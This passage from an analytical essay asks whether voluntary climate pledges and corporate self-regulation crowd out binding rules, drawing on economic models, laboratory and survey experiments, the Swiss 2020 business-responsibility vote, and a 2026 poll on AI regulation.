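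The search for hard rules has not ended entirely. Campaigners and some small island states want a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. The Cairo Review reports that they plan to start with a few willing countries and do not expect large producers such as the United States to join. The Paris Agreement does not prevent such a treaty, but governments that dislike the proposal can say that an existing treaty already covers the subject.

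### Hale's defence of catalytic cooperation

Some defenders of Paris argue only that it was the best agreement available. The political scientist Thomas Hale goes further in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), arguing that climate change differs from the problem that binding targets are meant to solve.

The case for enforcement usually starts from the prisoners' dilemma, as Downs and colleagues' does. Hale points to three features of climate policy that do not fit:

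- Cutting emissions often has local benefits. A city that closes a coal plant gets cleaner air whatever other countries do.
- Countries and companies differ widely in how much they want to act, and some will act alone.
- Action can become cheaper as more of it happens. Early buyers of solar panels paid for the factories and experience that made panels affordable for later buyers.

Hale argues that, under these conditions, the main obstacle is that many countries see no reason to start acting, more than that countries cheat. Penalties would do little about that, because a government with no interest in acting will not sign a treaty that contains them. An agreement should instead let willing countries move first, publicize what they achieve and help others follow. As costs fall and new industries gain political influence, governments that once refused should come to favour stronger action.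 On this view, pledges can start out weak, provided that they get stronger.

The theory fits the growth of clean energy quite well. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025 and that China and India are building renewables at record speed. Neither country accepted a binding limit on its emissions, but cheap equipment has made renewables more worthwhile for both. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even optimistic forecasts.

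The pledges fit Hale's mechanism less well. If falling costs make governments more willing to commit themselves, the third round should have been much stronger than the second, but it hardly changed projected warming. The United States, Canada and New Zealand have been reversing climate policies. Companies and workers who depend on fossil fuels also organize, so the mechanism works only if new industries gain influence faster than the old ones defend theirs. So far cheaper technology has done more than the pledge cycle to change behaviour, and much of that technology might have become cheaper without any agreement.

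Hale's argument also fits some kinds of emissions better than others. Solar power has local benefits and is getting cheaper, but capturing carbon dioxide from a cement works adds to a company's costs and does little for people nearby. For measures like carbon capture, the temptation to leave the work to others remains, and so does the case for enforcement.

The Paris Agreement probably displaced little that governments could have agreed to in 2015. A treaty with enforceable targets would have left out the United States, China and India, much as Kyoto's second period did. The agreement may since have made such a treaty less likely by taking enforcement off the agenda. This loss would be large only if some major emitters had become willing to accept binding targets, and there is little evidence that any have.

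### The International Court of Justice's opinion of 2025

A voluntary target can also become more binding if courts treat it as evidence of a legal duty. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The request began with law students in the Pacific, and the government of Vanuatu took it up. The court gave its unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, on 23 July 2025.

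The court held that each party must use due diligence to make its pledge reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. It rejected the argument of several large emitters that the content of a pledge is entirely up to the country that makes it. How much a country must do depends on its past emissions, wealth and circumstances. Parties must also make a serious effort to carry out their pledges. Missing a target is not automatically a breach, but failing to take reasonable steps towards it can be.

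The court also treated 1.5°C as the parties' main temperature goal, although the agreement's text gives more weight to "well below 2°C". It relied on decisions from the 2021 Glasgow and 2023 Dubai conferences, where governments resolved to pursue the lower figure. Many of those governments probably regarded the decisions as political statements. The court used them to interpret a binding treaty, so repeated soft commitments did make a legal duty more demanding.

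A country that leaves the agreement still has some duties. The court found that customary law, which binds all states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation, if the injured country can prove a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage.

The opinion is not binding, and the court cannot hear a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Its effect will come mainly through national courts and governments that want to avoid lawsuits. Based on Guzman and Meyer's argument about the consequences of broken promises, cautious governments may promise less if courts hold them to their pledges.

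The third round of pledges hardly reduced projected warming, even though more than 100 of the 167 came after September 2025, when the court's opinion was already public. But officials had prepared many of those pledges before the court ruled, so the round due in 2030 will be a better test of whether the opinion makes governments promise more.

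## Models and laboratory games of weak climate agreements

Economists study weak climate agreements with models and laboratory games, in which they can change one rule of an agreement and keep the others fixed. They can't rerun the real climate talks without voluntary pledges to see whether governments would have accepted binding targets. Most of these studies show that easy agreements achieve little, and only a few address whether they prevent hard ones.

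### An example with ten countries

Suppose that ten countries can each cut their emissions. Every unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to each of the ten. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

A country that considers only its own interests stops at one unit, where the cost of cutting a little more equals its own benefit. If all ten do this, each gains 10 from the total cut at a cost of 0.5, for a net benefit of 9.5. But each unit is worth 10 to the group, so the best joint plan is for every country to cut 10 units. Each then gains 100 at a cost of 50, for a net benefit of 50. Under a modest deal to cut 2 units each, a country gains 20 at a cost of 2, for a net benefit of 18. That is 8.5 more than when countries act alone, or about 21% of the possible improvement of 40.5.

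Now suppose that one country breaks its promise and cuts one unit while the others keep theirs. It saves (*q*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses *q* − 1 in benefits, so cheating gains it

(*q*² − 1)/2 − (*q* − 1) = (*q* − 1)²/2.

| Cut by each country | Net benefit to each | Share of the possible improvement | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no agreement) | 9.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 21% | 0.5 |
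| 5 | 37.5 | 69% | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 40.5 |

The best deal is almost five times as valuable as the modest one, but the gain from cheating is 81 times as large. Under the modest deal, a government gains only 0.5 by cheating, so a little embarrassment is enough to deter it. If the others respond by suspending the deal for one period, the cheater loses 8.5, seventeen times what it gained. Under the best deal, the cheater gains 40.5 and loses the same amount from a one-period suspension, so a government that cares more about the present than the future will cheat unless the punishment lasts longer. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern with tariffs.

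The example explains why easy deals hold without enforcement and hard ones do not, but in it the easy deal does not crowd out the hard one. Signing the deal for 2 units does not change the costs and benefits of the deal for 10. An easy deal can displace a hard one only if something connects them, such as an election or the countries' bargaining positions.

### Why an incumbent might prefer a weak treaty

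Governments spend years negotiating environmental treaties that lack effective enforcement, and some then fail to ratify them or withdraw. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, suggest that politicians choose such treaties because doing so helps them win elections.

In one model, a country's pollution harms another country. The two governments negotiate a treaty under which the polluting country must either clean up or suffer a sanction. That country then elects either a green party or a brown party, and the winner decides whether to comply. Everyone there dislikes the cost of complying, but the green party minds it least and the brown party most. The median voter, whose choice decides the election, is in between.

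Suppose that complying with a treaty costs the green party 4, the median voter 6 and the brown party 8. With a sanction above 8, either party would comply, and with one below 4, neither would. In both cases the parties would act the same way, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one of them. With a sanction between 4 and 8, only the green party would comply, and Battaglini and Harstad call such a treaty weak.

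A green incumbent does best with a sanction just under 8, because the median voter would then rather pay 6 to comply than suffer the sanction, and only the green party will comply. A brown incumbent does best with a sanction just over 4, because the voter would then rather suffer the sanction, and only the brown party will refuse to comply. Either incumbent can therefore win votes with a treaty that the other party would handle differently. The foreign government agrees because the model allows side payments. If holding office is valuable enough, the incumbent always signs a weak treaty.

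The same motive makes the target too high. Suppose that 10 units of abatement is the right amount, but a brown government would deliver 8 units less than the treaty required. If the parties are equally likely to win, negotiators can bring the average back to 10 by setting the target at 14, since a green government would then deliver 14 and a brown one 6. The more the incumbent values office, the wider this gap becomes. The higher target makes the treaty look more ambitious than the strong treaty it replaces.

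This is crowding out within a single negotiation. If governments could sign only strong treaties, a treaty would not affect the election, and the incumbents would sign one whenever it was worthwhile. The option of a weak treaty gives them a reason not to sign a strong one. But the model also predicts weak treaties where no treaty would be worthwhile, and those displace no strong treaty.

Tougher penalties may not make compliance more likely. An incumbent can make compliance cheaper for later governments by investing in clean technology. If public shaming raises the penalty for breaking the treaty, the incumbent can invest less, which keeps the other party unwilling to comply and leaves the chance of compliance unchanged.

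Battaglini and Harstad find some support for their model in the Kyoto talks. American negotiators had aimed to hold emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Gore took charge and pushed for a 7% cut. Gore planned to run for president in 2000 and, according to a senior official, expected climate policy to win votes. But the Senate had already opposed such a treaty, so Gore might not have been able to ratify it as president unless the election had also changed the Senate. Australia and New Zealand fit the model better. In both countries, conservative governments negotiated the protocol and Labour governments later ratified it.

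Their statistics are less convincing. Across 31 environmental agreements and 151 countries, democracies were more likely to sign, as the model predicts. Battaglini and Harstad then examined carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries and seven air-pollution treaties. A simple comparison suggested that treaties reduced emissions more in democracies, which contradicts the model, but the result reversed once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. The treaties mainly covered sulphur and other pollutants, so carbon dioxide is an indirect measure of whether they worked. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether any of these governments would otherwise have signed a stronger treaty.

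### Trading depth for participation

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020) compares the Kyoto and Paris methods of setting targets. In the Kyoto talks, countries traded concessions, so each country's target reflected the others' interests as well as its own. Under pledge-and-review, the Paris method, a country gives the others' interests less weight. Harstad calls this weight *w*, which equals 1 if a country values a benefit to another country as much as a benefit to itself, and 0 if it ignores the others.

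The ten-country example is a simplified version of this model. If all ten countries take part, each cuts 1 + 9*w* units. A weight of *w* = 1 gives the best deal, in which each country cuts 10 units, and *w* = 1/9 gives the modest deal, in which each cuts 2. Harstad finds that when participation is fixed, pledge-and-review leads to smaller cuts, less investment in clean technology and lower welfare.

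The comparison can change when countries decide for themselves whether to join. In an agreement with *n* members, each member cuts *w*(*n* − 1) units more than it would alone. A member that leaves saves the net cost of those extra units, which is half their square. But the other *n* − 1 members stop taking its interests into account, so each of them cuts *w* less. Staying is worthwhile only if

*w*(*n* − 1) ≥ [*w*(*n* − 1)]²/2, or *n* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

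With full weight, only three countries join. They cut 3 units each, the other seven cut 1 each, and each member nets 11.5. With a weight of one ninth, the agreement could hold up to 19 countries, so all ten join and net 18 each. Every country does better under the modest deal, including the seven that would have stayed out of the deep one and netted 15.5 each.

Some countries might join a deep agreement whatever the others do. Harstad gives the example of European Union members, which cannot easily leave an environmental agreement on their own. The table shows how the ten-country example changes with the number of such countries.

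| Agreement | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, all ten countries | 18 | – | 180 |
| Deep, 3 countries | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| Deep, 4 countries | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| Deep, 5 countries | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| Deep, 6 countries | 22 | 39.5 | 290 |

With four or five committed countries, the members prefer the modest agreement, even though the deep one is better for the ten countries as a whole, because the deep one makes them pay for benefits that go mostly to outsiders. In the full model, Harstad also finds that the original members switch to pledge-and-review too soon from the world's point of view. The easy agreement then displaces a hard one that was attainable and would have done more good.

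Harstad also estimates that if the weight under the Paris Agreement was just low enough to attract 195 countries, the countries with Kyoto targets would have preferred pledge-and-review once there were 28 or fewer of them. Kyoto had 37 countries with binding targets, and the European Union had 28 members when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The match with the EU's membership is suggestive, but Harstad worked backwards from the number of participants and offers the calculation only as an illustration. In the model, every member does more than it would have done alone. But if some countries join with pledges that require nothing new, the number of participants overstates what pledge-and-review achieves.

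The model also offers a benign explanation for the Paris Agreement's lack of enforcement. Countries have little reason to cheat on modest pledges, so the pledges can hold without being legally binding, whereas Kyoto's deeper targets needed legal force.

### Waiting for a binding deal

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments left binding commitments to later talks. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies what countries do while they wait. Two regions first choose their own policies, such as how much to invest in clean buildings or power plants. Later they negotiate binding limits on emissions and can pay each other as part of the deal. Each region receives what it would have had if the talks failed, plus a share of the gain from agreeing.

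This gives a region a reason to make failure worse for the other. Suppose each region would have 50 if the talks failed, and the two together would have 120 if the talks succeeded. They split the gain of 20 equally and end up with 60 each. Now suppose one region builds coal plants before the talks. If the talks failed, it would have 48, and its extra pollution would leave the other region with 42. The plants also make emissions more expensive to cut, so a deal is now worth 115 in total. The gain from agreeing is 25, and after an equal split the region with the coal plants has 60.5 and the other has 54.5. Building the plants has gained the first region 0.5 and reduced the combined total by 5.

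Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship, and it is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power. A region with little bargaining power has a different reason to delay. It expects a deal to leave it only slightly better off, so it prepares for a world without one, in which it would pollute more and have less use for clean equipment. A third effect appears if each extra tonne of emissions does more harm than the last. A region that commits itself to high emissions then makes further pollution more harmful to the other region, which has to cut more.

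All three effects keep emissions higher, even after the regions sign their binding deal, than a deal at the start would have. In some versions of the model, but not all, emissions end up higher than if the regions had never negotiated. When the early choice is how much clean equipment to install, regions that expect a deal invest as much as regions that expect none, and the deal then reduces their emissions.

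Of these models, this one comes closest to crowding out over time, because the eventual hard agreement is weaker, but the damage comes from the delay. If governments could not have agreed on binding limits in 2009, an easy agreement did further harm only if it encouraged them to prepare for later bargaining. Promising a binding treaty by a certain date could encourage such preparation. It could also help by keeping reluctant governments in the negotiations, as the ozone talks suggest.

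An easy agreement can also reduce the damage if it restricts what countries do in the meantime. Beccherle and Tirole are especially concerned about permits for future emissions. A government that sells these permits early has less reason to protect their price later, so it will issue more permits and allow more pollution. Beccherle and Tirole recommend that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least limit early sales and the saving of permits for later years.

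In Harstad's model, repeated short agreements also discourage investment in clean technology. A country that invests just before a new round of pledges has to share the benefit, because the others expect more from it in the next round. In the last year before new pledges, countries therefore invest no more than they would without an agreement. Longer pledges avoid this problem, but they leave targets too low once countries have invested and could do more.

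In other models, starting small works better. Karatayev et al. (2020), in *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, find that regional agreements followed by global ones reduce emissions faster than either kind alone. In their model, regional agreements are more promising when few countries are willing to act, but they slow the adoption of a global agreement, so the result depends on when countries switch.

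### Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review game

In the models, people consistently pursue their own interests. Researchers use laboratory games to test how people behave when they can make promises and judge one another. For *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) recruited 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of five.

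Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €19. Players could keep or contribute their chips, and every contributed chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this "catastrophe" fell steadily to zero at 100.

A group had only 25 cheap black chips, so it had to contribute expensive red ones to avoid the catastrophe. Once a group had contributed more than 50 chips, another red chip cost its owner €1 but was worth €0.45 to each player, counting the lower risk, or €2.25 to all five. Each player ended with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

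Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual contributions and made their actual contributions in two stages. Everyone could see the targets and pledges, which were not binding. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect pay. The table compares these three treatments with the one that had no grades.

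| When players gave grades | Targets | Pledges | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Between the two stages of contributions | No clear change | Somewhat higher | No clear change |
| After all contributions | Higher | Higher | 19% higher, but possibly by chance |

Reviews affected players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Players proposed targets of about 79 chips without grades, and about 13 chips more when they expected grades after the pledges or at the end. Higher targets led to higher pledges, and players who pledged more tended to contribute more, but the effect weakened at each step. In every treatment, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. Grades at the end reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%.

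The grades also show that players could easily earn approval with a promise. When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. After seeing all the contributions, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more, because those players often contributed less than they had promised. The average grade worsened from 2.1 after the pledges to 3.6 at the end.

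Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, which gave them at least an even chance of escaping the catastrophe, while six contributed 50 or fewer, which made the catastrophe certain. The successful groups had set high targets and made high pledges, but so had some of the others. The main difference was that the successful groups had almost no players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six failing groups averaged between one and two such players, and their other players responded by giving less in the second stage.

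Barrett and Dannenberg find no evidence that reviews harm cooperation, though they mention earlier work by Dannenberg in which other non-binding arrangements undermined cooperation by giving players another source of frustration. Their own game shows that pledge-and-review is weak, but not whether pledge-and-review prevents something stronger, because every group made pledges, including those without grades, and no group could choose a binding agreement instead.

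### Later experiments

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) did include groups without pledges. The 371 participants, recruited in Singapore, played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Producing more earned them more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. Purely selfish players would each produce 25.8 units, with a 60% risk of disaster. The best level for the group was 19.2 units, with a risk of about a third.

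After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. Players pledged a maximum production, voted on the set of pledges, and then decided individually whether to join. In some groups, members who exceeded their pledge paid a penalty for every extra unit. The penalty was high enough to bring production down to the best level if everyone joined with an ambitious pledge. Some groups also rated their members, and the player with the best reputation had a tree planted in their name.

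Neither pledges nor penalties reduced production. Players averaged 23.5 units without pledges, 23.6 with them and 24.0 with pledges and penalties. In the groups with pledges alone, 85% of players joined and about 90% of their decisions kept to the pledge, but only a third of the pledges were below what the player had already been producing. With penalties, compliance was higher, at 98%, but only 19% of pledges were below earlier production. Players could avoid the penalties by pledging little or staying out. High compliance was therefore little evidence of depth, as Downs and colleagues had argued about treaties.

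The comparison with groups that had no agreement is the most useful evidence on crowding out. If making an easy promise had led players to feel that they had done enough, production should have been higher in groups with an agreement, but it was not. The comparison tests only whether pledges reduce voluntary restraint, not whether they make a group less willing to adopt binding rules.

Groups can cooperate better when a rule binds everyone. Del Ponte and colleagues review earlier games in which players voted on automatic penalties for the whole group. Contributions rose when the penalties were high enough to make selfish behaviour unprofitable, while smaller penalties had mixed results. Governments cannot impose a treaty on a country that refuses to join, so these games are a poor guide to climate talks, but they do suggest that a hard agreement would work if countries could agree to one.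 Pledges can also work when they are enforceable. In a simplified laboratory version of Harstad's bargaining game, pledge-and-review improved results in every setting, apparently because willing players could test their partners' intentions without risk.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new pledge is supposed to go further than its last. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested a similar rule with 368 participants in groups of four. Players received 100 units in each of five rounds, and every unit they contributed paid 0.5 to each member of the group. Under the ratchet rule, a player could never contribute less than in the previous round. In some groups players made one decision per round, while in others they could build up their contribution in five smaller steps.

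| Rules | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

The ratchet made players cautious in their first commitments, because they could not withdraw later if others took advantage of them. They started so low that the later increases did not raise the average. But the game lasted only five rounds, and by the end players under the ratchet with one decision per round were contributing three times as much as those without it. They might have come out ahead in a longer game, although Gallier and colleagues' simulations suggest that the increases would eventually level off.

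Smaller steps almost doubled average contributions, with or without the ratchet. A player who gives a little at a time can see whether the others reciprocate before giving more, and so risks less. This supports part of Abbott and Snidal's case for limited first commitments. But the players took their small steps within the same game and did not have to move from a voluntary arrangement to a binding one, which is where a reluctant government can refuse to go on.

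Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, tested more directly whether players cooperate better on a hard task if they begin with an easier one, in which contributors keep more of the benefit for themselves. Starting with the easier task did not increase trust, and neither it nor pledge-and-review improved cooperation. This is evidence against the hope that easy cooperation leads to harder cooperation, but it does not show that starting with the easier task does harm.

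An experiment could test for crowding out by having some groups make voluntary pledges before they vote on binding rules, while others vote without pledging. If fewer of the pledging groups chose binding rules, the pledges would have crowded out those rules. None of these games includes that comparison. The players also have no voters to answer to, so the games cannot be used to test whether a visible agreement relieves public pressure on a government.

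## Survey experiments on voluntary action by industry

Survey experiments include voters, whom the climate games left out. Researchers ask people how strongly they support a law, tell some of them that companies are already tackling the problem voluntarily, and see whether this lowers support. Most of these experiments concern companies and domestic laws rather than governments and treaties, but a voluntary programme is to a law roughly what an easy agreement is to a hard one. The researchers also usually decide at random who reads about which programme. Where they do, outside events can't explain differences between the groups, whereas such events may explain much of the decline in protest after the 1963 test ban.

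### Why companies restrain themselves

Companies often adopt rules that no law requires. Many activists now pressure companies instead of legislatures, because new laws are slow to pass and easy to block. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) cites an estimate that private certification schemes govern 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries, partly because of such campaigns.

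Companies may also restrain themselves to prevent a stricter law. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth 1 to the people who live nearby, and campaigning for it would cost them 6. If they are sure to win, campaigning leaves them 4 better off. But if companies first cut 4 units voluntarily, the law would add only 6 more. That equals the cost of the campaign, so people have no reason to campaign. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid cutting the other 6 units.

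Some economists defend voluntary programmes on these grounds, because they save everyone the cost of a political fight. Companies also have to cut more where the threat of a law is stronger. If the campaign cost only 2, they would have to cut 8 units to prevent it. But all this assumes that people judge the programme correctly. If companies cut 1 unit and people believe they have cut 4, people give up a campaign that would have left them 4 better off and gain only 1.

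Critics of corporate pledges expect this kind of mistake. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark choices for corporate reform*, quotes the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who argue that promises to look after workers and communities raise "illusory hopes that could deflect pressures to adopt laws". Other theories predict that voluntary action leads to stricter rules. A company that can meet a high standard cheaply may adopt it hoping to trigger a law that costs its rivals more. Regulators may also demand more from a company once it has shown what it can do.

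### Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments

The leading evidence for pressure relief comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018). They surveyed three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, environmental activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

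The experiments covered six environmental issues, including whether the government should ban all plastic packaging for food and drink. Participants rated their support for a strict law from 0 to 100, read about a voluntary programme by companies, and then rated the law again.

Each programme was either deep or shallow, and either all or only half of the companies in the industry had joined it. This let Malhotra and colleagues test whether people respond to how much a programme would achieve or simply to its existence.

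Even shallow programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups when every company joined, but programmes that only half the companies joined usually had little effect. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the reduction only when nearly all companies took part. The published article makes the weaker claim that the reduction was strongest when all of them did.

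People may therefore give participation more weight than they should. If every company cut its plastic packaging by 10%, the total would fall by 10%. If half of the companies, with half of the packaging, cut theirs by 50%, the total would fall by 25%. People who cared only about the amount of plastic would be more satisfied with the second programme. But they would also have a good reason to want a law, since only a law can make the other half of the industry act.

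The need for full participation also limits how companies can use this strategy. A voluntary programme that prevents a law benefits every company in the industry, including those that contribute nothing, so industry-wide programmes are hard to organize without some threat of punishment.

The results for activists and officials are especially important because these groups start campaigns and draft rules, which most voters never do, and an activist who loses interest may lead many supporters to do the same. Activists too became less eager for a strict law, even though they know the subject better than most people and might be expected to recognise a shallow programme.

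The laws in the experiments were severe, however, so a fall in support for them is not necessarily a fall in support for every binding rule. Someone who stops supporting a total ban on plastic packaging may still want a tax on it or a recycling requirement. The fall in support is not necessarily harmful either, because a total ban might not be worthwhile once companies have solved part of the problem.

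### Experiments that found little or no crowding out

Dana and Nadler set out two competing hypotheses. People may think that companies are managing the problem, so a law is unnecessary. Or a company's announcement may draw attention to a problem people had ignored and persuade them that it needs a law. For example, a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs might make a shopper think about how hens live for the first time.

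In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that when companies announce a change in their practices, support for laws requiring the same practice can rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to win over the public. The result does not necessarily conflict with Malhotra and colleagues' findings, because a law that makes everyone follow the companies' new practice goes no further than those companies already have, while a total ban goes much further.

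*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, a larger project by the law professors Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), tested both possibilities in two randomized studies. The samples totaled more than 2,800 participants and were designed to represent the US population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for such corporate efforts. The studies used real companies' pledges and laws that governments had adopted or were debating.

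The first study concerned Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and its position on proposed laws that would require customers to pay a deposit on each bottle, refunded when they return the bottle. Some participants read about the pledges, and some learned that the company supported or opposed such a law. Coca-Cola had supported these laws in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone.

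In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They then rated three possible rules: a complete ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a labelling requirement. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues repeated Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with an industry-wide programme.

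| Voluntary programme | Comparison | Change in support for regulation (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's pledges | Between groups | No significant change |
| Walmart's efforts | Between groups | Up about 3 points |
| Walmart's efforts | Same people, before and after | Up about 5 points |
| Whole industry | Same people, all participants | No significant change |
| Whole industry | Same people, only those who passed a check | Down less than 2 points |

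The check in the last row tested whether participants had taken in the description. Even among those who passed, the drop was small and only marginally significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that voluntary efforts are unlikely to have much effect on what the general public wants from government.

The second study also suggests why the overall change was small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to believe that somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who believed this supported regulation less. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, and people who thought so supported regulation more. Pressure relief may therefore have occurred, but the second effect masked it. The evidence about beliefs is weaker than the rest because Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the descriptions but could not assign the beliefs.

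The failed replication matters a great deal because it used the issue on which the original effect had been largest. But it covered only the public, and Malhotra and colleagues' findings for activists and officials have not been retested in this way. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on how voluntary efforts affect which targets activists choose or how much influence companies have with regulators.

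### Credible and less credible programmes in Switzerland

In November 2018, two years before a national vote on the subject, a team at ETH Zurich asked Swiss citizens how the country should regulate Swiss companies' conduct abroad. The project, led by the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, examined whether voluntary measures by business could soften demands for state regulation (*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?*, 2019).

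*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,564 of these citizens. About 60% supported state intervention to begin with. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary by the Swiss research programme that funded the work, reports that the drop in support for regulation depended on companies accepting outside audits and continuing to cooperate across industries. An earlier summary, from NRP 73 (2021), adds that accusations of greenwashing, or false environmental claims, could cancel the effect. The public was therefore harder to satisfy than critics of corporate pledges fear, at least when someone pointed out a programme's faults.

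A credible programme can still require little, because an audit, like a treaty's compliance record, does not measure how much was promised. If audits reassure people about such a programme, they could further reduce the pressure for stronger rules.

### The Swiss vote of November 2020

The research concerned the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposed amendment to the Swiss constitution. It would have required companies to check whether their operations abroad harmed people or the environment. It would also have made them liable for damage caused by companies they controlled, unless they could prove they had taken all due care. Injured people could have sued in Swiss courts.

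Swiss citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months. A coalition of humanitarian and environmental groups submitted 120,418 signatures in October 2016, and early polls showed overwhelming support. Parliament spent much of the next four years debating how to respond. It could pass an indirect counter-proposal, a milder law that takes effect only if the amendment fails.

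The lower chamber wanted a fairly strict version and the upper chamber a weaker one. In June 2020 they agreed on a text close to the upper chamber's. Companies would have to report on human rights and the environment, and check more thoroughly for child labour and minerals from conflict zones. Parliament took account of what other European countries were doing and left out liability in Swiss courts. The law still went beyond the existing policy of round-table discussions.

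On 29 November 2020, 50.73% of voters approved the amendment. It failed because an amendment also needs majorities in most of the cantons, the Swiss states, and this one won only 8½ of 23 cantonal votes. The milder law took effect in 2022.

*Public Demand for Extraterritorial Environmental and Social Public Goods Provision*, by Kolcava and colleagues, is a second study from the same survey as Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer (2022). It describes the counter-proposal as a strategy to undermine support for the amendment by changing the alternative. Voters who rejected liability would now get reporting rules instead of round tables. Opponents of the amendment used this argument. The day after the vote, a headline on the *Corporate social responsibility* page of economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, called the result a "No to a risky experiment and a Yes to modern ESG regulation".

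The survey suggests that the strategy could work. Its 3,010 participants chose between pairs of policies with randomly varied features. Among people who had read nothing about international rules, requiring companies to publish reports made a policy 4.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen than requiring only round tables. Adding liability raised the advantage to 5.2 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Many voters may therefore have considered the reporting law nearly as good as the stricter amendment.

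However, the counter-proposal was less attractive on another feature. Participants strongly preferred that Switzerland act regardless of what other countries did. A policy that did so was about 18 percentage points more likely to win than one that waited for economies worldwide to act.

It is unclear whether the amendment would have passed without the counter-proposal. It fell 3½ cantonal votes short, mostly because of conservative rural cantons, so a slightly larger national majority might not have been enough. Business groups and most political leaders also campaigned against it, and their campaign alone could have reduced its early lead. The counter-proposal probably cost it some votes, but nobody has measured how many.

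The campaigners lost, but Rudolph and colleagues conclude that public pressure still led politicians to pass a law that they themselves had not wanted, and that this law goes further than the rules in several other rich democracies. In this case the threat of a hard rule produced the milder one, much as the theory of self-regulation predicts.

### American opinion on AI rules in June 2026

Artificial intelligence raises the same question, because leading AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments while governments debate binding rules. Polls show what people would choose if offered both. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute designed and ran the poll itself, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

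Most of the policy questions offered two options, and the institute sometimes paired the same option with different alternatives:

| Option | Alternative | Chose the option | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
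| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with mandatory AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |
| Required government review of AI models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

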